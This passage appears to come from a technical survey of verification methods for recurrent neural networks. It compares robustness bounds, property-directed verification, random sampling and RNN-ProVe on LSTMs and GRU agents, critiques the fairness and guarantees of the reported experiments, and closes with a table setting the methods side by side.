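A sound verifier gives a lower bound on an input's true robustness radius, and a successful attack gives an upper bound. Ko and colleagues measured both bounds for plain networks and for an LSTM with 32 hidden neurons that reads digit images in slices. With four slices, the LSTM's certified radius averaged 0.0202 per pixel and the attack succeeded at an average of 0.2546, so the average true radius lies between these values, which differ by a factor of about 13. With 14 slices, the bounds were 0.0099 and 0.3148, a factor of about 32 apart, so the gap widened with length, as it had for plain networks. A stronger attack or a tighter verifier would narrow it.

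They also computed an estimate called CLEVER, which samples gradients near the input to judge how quickly the correct class could lose its lead. For the LSTM with four slices, the estimate was 0.0765, between the two bounds. But CLEVER is not a lower bound, because sampling can miss the steepest gradient, which makes the estimated radius too large. For a plain network with 64 hidden neurons and 14 slices, with changes summed over all the pixels in a slice, CLEVER gave an average radius of 2.60, although the attack succeeded at an average of 2.11.

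## Methods that combine proof and sampling, compared on the same networks

A single check can combine proof and sampling. For example, a program can prove a property of a small automaton and then use random strings to test whether the automaton is a good enough substitute for the network. Two studies compared a combined method with simpler ones on the same networks. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested LSTMs that classify strings, and Marzari and Marchesini tested reinforcement-learning agents with GRUs.

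### Property-directed verification

To check whether L(R) ⊆ L(A), where R is the network and A describes the property, Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not wait for L* to finish learning an automaton. Property-directed verification checks every automaton that L* proposes along the way, however crude. For each proposed automaton H, the program does the following:

1. A model checker tests whether L(H) ⊆ L(A).
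2. If the inclusion fails, the model checker returns a string that H accepts and A rejects, and the program runs the network on it.
3. If the network accepts the string too, it is a real violation, and the program reports it and stops.
4. If the network rejects the string, the violation is spurious. L* receives the string as a counterexample and proposes a new automaton.
5. If the inclusion holds, the program tests L(R) ⊆ L(H) on random strings. Any string that the network accepts and H rejects goes back to L*. If the required number of draws turns up no such string, the program prints "Property satisfied".

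Suppose the leaky network, which halves its state at each step and then adds 3 for a or 0 for b, accepts a string if its state is below 4. Let A require a b somewhere after every a. L* tries the empty string, a and b, and the network accepts all three, so the first H accepts every string. The model checker then returns a, which A rejects but the network accepts, so the program has found a real violation after trying three strings. If the model checker had returned aa instead, the network would have rejected it, since its state would be 4.5, and L* would have had to improve H.

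If the network accepts only below 3, it rejects the string a. L* then tries aa and ab and proposes an automaton identical to A. The inclusion holds, the random strings reveal no disagreement, and the program prints "Property satisfied".

The statistical guarantee follows from the two inclusion tests. A violation is a string that the network accepts and A rejects. H accepts only strings that A accepts, so every violation is among the strings that the network accepts and H rejects. If a random string is in that set with probability below ε, the probability that it is a violation is also below ε.

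A "Property satisfied" verdict means the same as it does in plain sampling, so the combined method can only improve on sampling by finding violations sooner. The combined method can take longer to pass a good network, because L* has to keep learning until H accepts nearly everything the network accepts, including strings unrelated to the property. Khmelnitsky and colleagues do not guarantee that the program stops.

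The method also requires the property as a finite automaton. *On the fly Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks through Automata Learning* removes this requirement by learning only the violating strings, so the property can be any rule that a program can check on a single string, including balanced brackets.

### Three methods on 30 LSTMs

To compare the methods, Khmelnitsky and colleagues generated random automata with up to 30 states over a five-letter alphabet and trained an LSTM for each one on strings the automaton had labelled. They kept only the LSTMs with more than 95% accuracy on the training strings. For an automaton with q states, the LSTM had 1 + q/10 layers of 20q hidden values each, so the largest possible network had four layers of 600 hidden values.

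Each property came from the automaton that had labelled the LSTM's training strings, with some of its rejecting states turned into accepting ones. The property therefore allows every string the LSTM was supposed to accept, and more, so an LSTM that had learned its language perfectly would satisfy all of its properties. There were 30 LSTMs and 138 properties in total.

Each method had ten minutes per property, with ε and δ both set to 0.0005:

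| Method | Average time | Properties found violated | Average length of the violating string | Average runs of the network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 92 s | 122 | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract an automaton, then check it | 444 s | 30 | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed verification | 21 s | 109 | 11 | 28,318 |

Extracting an automaton before model checking did much worse than property-directed verification. L* had to approximate the whole network before model checking could start, and the final automata averaged 319 states, compared with 26 for the property-directed method. Most of that extra detail was irrelevant to the property. Both methods used the same formula to set the size of their random tests, so test size does not explain the difference.

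Sampling found the most violations, and every violation it reports is real, so at least 122 of the 138 properties were false, although all the networks had passed the accuracy threshold. Property-directed verification missed at least 13 of these. If its average running time includes every run, at most four of the misses can have been timeouts, because five ten-minute runs alone would push the average over 138 properties above 21 seconds. In that case, the program printed "Property satisfied" for at least nine false properties. This is consistent with its guarantee, because the violations may have had a probability below 0.0005.

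### The sample sizes were unequal

The comparison with plain sampling is less fair because, at these settings, the sampler had to test 16.6 million strings before it could pass a network, about a thousand times as many as the automaton methods use in their first random test.

It could not have done so within the time limit. Based on the averages in the table, the sampler ran a network about 3,100 times per second. At that speed, 16.6 million strings take about an hour and a half, so the sampler could only find a violation or time out. If it timed out on the 16 properties where it found no violation, those runs account for about 70 of its average 92 seconds, and it averaged about 25 seconds on the other 122 properties.

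At the measured speed, plain sampling would need about five seconds to test 15,200 strings, enough to support the same verdict if none failed, while the property-directed method takes 21 seconds. But stopping there would also find fewer violations. Plain sampling averaged 25 seconds, or about 79,000 strings, so some of the 122 violations must have taken far more than 15,200 draws to find. The larger sample made plain sampling slower but helped it find more violations than the property-directed method.

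The experiment therefore does not show which method finds more violations for the same effort. A fair test would give both methods the same number of runs, such as the 28,318 that the property-directed method used on average. It would also need to draw strings the same way for both, since the property-directed method finds fewer violations with uniformly random letters than with strings from its current automaton.

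The paper's proof of the sampling guarantee mistakenly swaps ε and δ in the formula for the sample size. This does not affect these results, because the experiments always set ε and δ to the same value.

### Failures that repeat

Unlike random testing, property-directed verification also produces an automaton that can help find errors related to the first one. In one case, the method found that an LSTM wrongly accepted the string abcee. In the learned automaton, the letters abce lead from the start state back to itself. If the automaton describes the network correctly here, the LSTM should also accept strings that repeat abce before the final e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues tested this on abcee, abceabcee and so on, up to 100 repetitions. The LSTM wrongly accepted all 100 strings, the longest of which has 401 letters.

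Khmelnitsky and colleagues call such a pattern a faulty flow. The program searches for one by running H and A side by side on the violating string. At each point in the string, it looks for loops, meaning sequences of letters that bring both automata back to the states they are in. For each loop, it makes 100 strings by inserting the loop 1 to 100 times at that point, then runs the network on them. If more than 20 of the 100 strings are violations, it reports a faulty flow. It found one for 81 of the 109 violations, or 74%.

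This is useful for debugging, because a developer learns that the network mishandles a pattern and not just one odd string. A violation found by sampling is harder to generalise, because a string of 111 letters has 6,216 substrings that could be repeated, and without an automaton the developer has no indication of which to try.

The threshold of 20 out of 100 is lenient, however. If a network wrongly accepts a quarter of all long strings, many loops will pass the threshold by chance, and the program may try several loops per violation. Repeating the test with random insertions of the same length would show how many of the 81 patterns depend on the loop.

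### Robust strings and contact tracing

Khmelnitsky and colleagues also compared the methods on robustness, using LSTMs that had learned their languages with 100% accuracy. The languages included two very simple ones, strings of even length and strings of a's and b's with a c at each end. For each LSTM, they took 100 accepted and 100 rejected strings and checked whether changing up to five letters could alter the LSTM's classification.

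Every method found the networks robust. The property-directed method took 15.7 seconds on average and plain sampling took 24.0. A third version, which built an automaton for all the allowed variants of a string and then sampled from it, took 32.5 seconds. With ε and δ at 0.01, plain sampling needs about 26,500 strings, while the first random test of the property-directed method needs only 530. The property-directed method therefore took only about a third less time, even though this test used one fiftieth as many strings. With equal sample sizes, plain sampling would probably have been faster.

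On the communication protocol and the online shop, sampling time grew linearly with string length, while the property-directed method usually took 10 to 20 seconds regardless of length.

Another test used records of who met whom, and when, in workplaces, a hospital, a school, a conference and Kenyan households. An infection can pass along a chain of people only if each meeting happens after the previous one. Seven networks learned to recognise chains that meet this condition, with an average accuracy of 99% on test data. The property to be verified was weaker than the training task, since it required only that any two neighbours in an accepted chain had met at some time.

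All three methods found violations in all seven networks. Sampling took 0.48 seconds on average, the property-directed method 0.41, and extraction followed by checking about 656. This is a fairer comparison of speed because the two faster methods both stopped at a violation long before reaching the required sample size. When failures are this common, using the automaton saves almost no time over sampling alone.

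The property-directed method found only violations that were two people long, while those from sampling ranged from 2 to 71. Khmelnitsky and colleagues conclude from the short violations that the networks had learned wrong contacts or overlooked real ones. But the valid chains in the training data were 5 to 15 people long, so a mistake on a chain of two may only show that the network had never seen one so short.

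### Filtering the hidden states of an agent

RNN-ProVe (RNN Probabilistic Verification) estimates how many of an agent's possible hidden states lead to a bad action in a given situation, such as being in a maze cell next to an obstacle. Marzari and Marchesini proved that computing this number exactly is #P-hard. The hidden state depends on how the agent reached the cell, and the method tries to exclude hidden states that no route produces.

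It has four steps:

1. During training, record which hidden states the agent has in each state of the environment.
2. Train a classifier, a second neural network, to judge whether a given hidden state is feasible in a given state of the environment. A feasible hidden state is one that a real history can produce.
3. Draw candidate vectors at random from the whole range of hidden states and keep those that the classifier accepts.
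4. Give the agent each accepted vector as its memory, together with the current observation, and count how often it chooses the bad action.

Unlike property-directed verification, RNN-ProVe is not strictly a black-box method. Although it does not analyze the weights, it has to read hidden states during training and set them during the check. It also needs the true state of the environment, which the agent does not see.

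The main tests used an agent that crosses a grid from one corner to the opposite one. It sees only the neighbouring cells, and about a fifth of the cells contain obstacles. The property to verify is that the agent never chooses a move that leads to a collision. In a second task, two agents have to push a large box together, and the property is that both choose to push when they stand in front of it. Marzari and Marchesini trained ten agents or teams for each version of a task.

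For comparison, they adapted POPQORN's linear bounds to compute the same share, with a limit of 45 minutes. They also ran a sampler without the classifier. Both samplers drew a million candidates:

| Task | GRU size | Linear bounds | Unfiltered sampling | RNN-ProVe | Its stated margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 4×4 | 4 | 1.44% in 223 s | 23.87% | 1.42% in 0.027 s | 1.0 points |
| Grid, 8×8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 21.24% | 13.37% in 0.021 s | 1.05 points |
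| Grid, 16×16 | 12 | timed out | 4.94% | 0.79% in 0.022 s | 2.61 points |
| Box, 10×10 | 16 | not tested | not tested | 1.18% in 0.018 s | 1.76 points |
| Box, 20×20 | 32 | not tested | not tested | 1.73% in 0.048 s | 2.12 points |

Without filtering, the sampler reported about 17 times as many violations as RNN-ProVe on the smallest grid, because most of the vectors it sampled were memory states that the agent would never reach.

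The margins are wide compared with most of the estimates. On the 16×16 grid, Marzari and Marchesini report a violation rate below 1%, but with their margin the true rate could be anywhere from 0 to 3.4%. On the 8×8 grid, the 13% estimate is well above the margin, and the failures were concentrated in certain cells near obstacles. The agents had performed well in training, so their average score had not revealed the problem.

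For the two agents with the box, RNN-ProVe reports the failure rate of the worse agent. But the team fails if either agent does, so its rate can be higher. If each agent failed independently in 1.73% of cases, at least one would fail in about 3.4%.

### Does the classifier's accuracy support the guarantee?

Marzari and Marchesini prove a theorem that adds up three errors:

ε = ê + ε_clf + ε_ver

Here ê is the classifier's error rate on recorded examples held out from training. ε_clf allows for the limited number of these examples, and ε_ver allows for the limited number of accepted vectors. Both come from Hoeffding's inequality. On the 4×4 grid, the classifier accepted 127,359 of the million candidates. With 99% confidence overall, ê, ε_clf and ε_ver are about 0.03, 0.485 and 0.485 percentage points, which add up to the stated margin of 1.0.

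The term ε_ver is well founded, because the accepted vectors are independent draws from the region that the classifier accepts and therefore reliably estimate the share of violations in that region. It is much less clear that the region matches the feasible hidden states, which the other two terms are supposed to ensure.

The classifier's error rate may not hold during the check, because it was measured on held-out examples from the data collected for training, while the candidates are random vectors from the whole range. A classifier can be right on 99.97% of examples like those it was trained on and still be wrong on a large share of random vectors.

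The mismatch can be large, as the grid tasks show. Moves and observations are discrete, so an episode of limited length has finitely many possible histories, and the agent has finitely many feasible hidden states. A random vector of real numbers has essentially no chance of matching one exactly. Yet the classifier accepted 12.7% of the random vectors on the 4×4 grid. Strictly speaking, almost all of these acceptances are errors, even though the measured error rate was 0.03%. The classifier must be accepting a region around the recorded states. Testing that region may be sensible, since a tiny change in an agent's memory should not make it fail. But accuracy on recorded states does not determine how far the region should extend.

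Even if the error rate did apply to random vectors, the stated margin would be too small. The theorem measures the error as a share of all candidates, whereas the table gives violations as a share of the accepted ones. On the 16×16 grid, the classifier accepted 12.7% of the candidates and its error rate was 1.64%. Suppose that all the errors were feasible vectors that it wrongly rejected, and that the agent fails on every one of them. The true violation rate would then be

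(0.0079 × 0.127 + 0.0164) / (0.127 + 0.0164) ≈ 12%,

far outside the stated range of 0 to 3.4%. This is the worst case, and nothing suggests that it occurred, but a guarantee has to cover it.

The data also may not justify how the margins shrink. When the number of candidates rose from 100,000 to a million on the 4×4 grid, the stated margin fell from 3.11 to 1.0 points. These figures match the formula only if the held-out set is the same size as the set of accepted vectors, which grew from 12,637 to 127,359. Drawing more candidates does not enlarge the held-out set or provide more evidence about the classifier.

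Finally, the recorded data come from an agent that was still learning. The finished agent may no longer be able to produce a hidden state recorded early in training. States from the same episode also depend on one another, but Hoeffding's inequality assumes independent examples.

The best evidence for the classifier comes from the 4×4 grid, where Marzari and Marchesini could determine the feasible states exactly. The method based on linear bounds gave 1.44% with the exact states and 1.43% with the learned classifier. On the 8×8 grid, both methods used the learned classifier, so their agreement shows that sampling measures the region accurately but not that the region is right. On the larger tasks, there was nothing to compare with. The percentages are therefore plausible estimates, but the stated 99% confidence applies only to the region the classifier accepts.

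A tester can get a valid guarantee without a classifier by running the finished agent in independent episodes and counting how often it chooses the bad action in the situation of interest. By the formula for estimating a rate, 26,500 episodes that reach the situation give a margin of one percentage point with 99% confidence. This guarantee weights histories by how often they occur, so it provides little assurance about rare ones. Collecting enough episodes also takes a long time if the agent seldom reaches the situation.

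### What the timings leave out

On the 4×4 grid, RNN-ProVe took 0.027 seconds and linear bounds took 223 seconds, about 8,000 times as long. The shorter time covers only the final check. It cannot include collecting the data or training the classifier, for which Marzari and Marchesini used 1,000 passes through the data. Unfiltered sampling, which needs no classifier, took almost as long as RNN-ProVe, at 0.024 seconds.

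Leaving out the classifier's training time is reasonable if a tester checks many situations with the same agent, because one classifier serves for all of them. For a single question about a new agent, training could take most of the total time. The comparison on the 8×8 grid is less affected, because the method based on linear bounds also used the classifier. RNN-ProVe would still be faster on larger tasks even if training took several minutes, because that method did not finish within 45 minutes on the 16×16 grid.

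The slow times are also weak evidence about the best current provers. POPQORN dates from 2019, and later tools have tighter bounds and better rules for splitting. POPQORN was not built to measure volumes either, so the adapted version had to solve a harder problem than the original.

Agents that see only part of their surroundings can also be verified through an automaton. *Task-Aware Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* extracts a finite-state controller from a trained recurrent network. The controller and a model of the environment together form a Markov chain, a system that moves between states with fixed probabilities. A probabilistic model checker can then test properties of the chain efficiently. The result applies to the extracted controller. Marzari and Marchesini object that an earlier method of this kind, by Carr and colleagues, divides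 the hidden states into discrete regions whose number grows exponentially with the size of the hidden state.

### The methods side by side

The table below compares all the main families of methods. Its last column lists the largest recurrent networks from the experiments described so far. For example, the 45 steps for linear bounds come from Lin and Hong, the five time points for exact sets from Zhang and Xu, and the 20 steps for invariants from Jacoby and colleagues. These sizes can't be used to rank the methods, because the experiments used different properties, inputs and time limits.

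| Method | Access needed | Meaning of "holds" | Meaning of a reported failure | Growth with steps T and hidden size n | Largest networks shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrolling with a mixed-integer solver | weights | proof for T steps | real violation | up to 2^(nT) cases | two layers of 32 neurons, 10 steps |
| Exact sets | weights | proof for T steps | real violation | up to 2^(nT) sets, or nT binary variables | 7 neurons, 110 steps; 12 neurons, 5 time points |
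| Approximate sets | weights | proof for T steps | none, only "unknown" | one set, with a description that grows with T and n | one layer of 8 neurons or two of 4, 20 steps |
| Linear bounds | weights | proof for T steps | none, only "unknown" | about T²/2 rounds of substitution; up to 2^k parts after k splits | 128 neurons, 45 steps; LSTM with four layers of 256, 12 steps |
| Invariants | weights | proof for T steps or for all | usually none, only "unknown" | size of each query need not depend on T; finding an invariant gets harder with n | two layers of 4 neurons, 20 steps; two layers of 16, unlimited steps |
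| Contraction | weights | limit on the state at every length | none | does not depend on T; matrix calculations grow with n | GRU with 128 hidden values |
| Automaton extraction, then checking | runs, sometimes hidden states | the automaton has the property | possibly spurious until the network confirms it | depends mainly on the size of the automaton | LSTMs with up to four layers of 600 |
| Random sampling | runs | with confidence 1 − δ, violations have probability below ε | real violation | number of runs fixed; each run takes time proportional to T and about n² | the same LSTMs |
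| Guided tests and attacks | runs, hidden states or gradients | no failure found, no guarantee | real violation, if the altered input should keep its answer | each run as for sampling; more inputs to search as T grows | the speech recogniser DeepSpeech |
| Property-directed verification | runs | the same as for random sampling | real violation | depends on the size of the automaton and the length of the strings | the same LSTMs as for extraction |
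| RNN-ProVe | hidden states and environment states | estimated share of violations among accepted hidden states | bad action from a hidden state that may not be feasible | number of samples fixed; training the classifier comes on top | GRUs with 32 hidden values |
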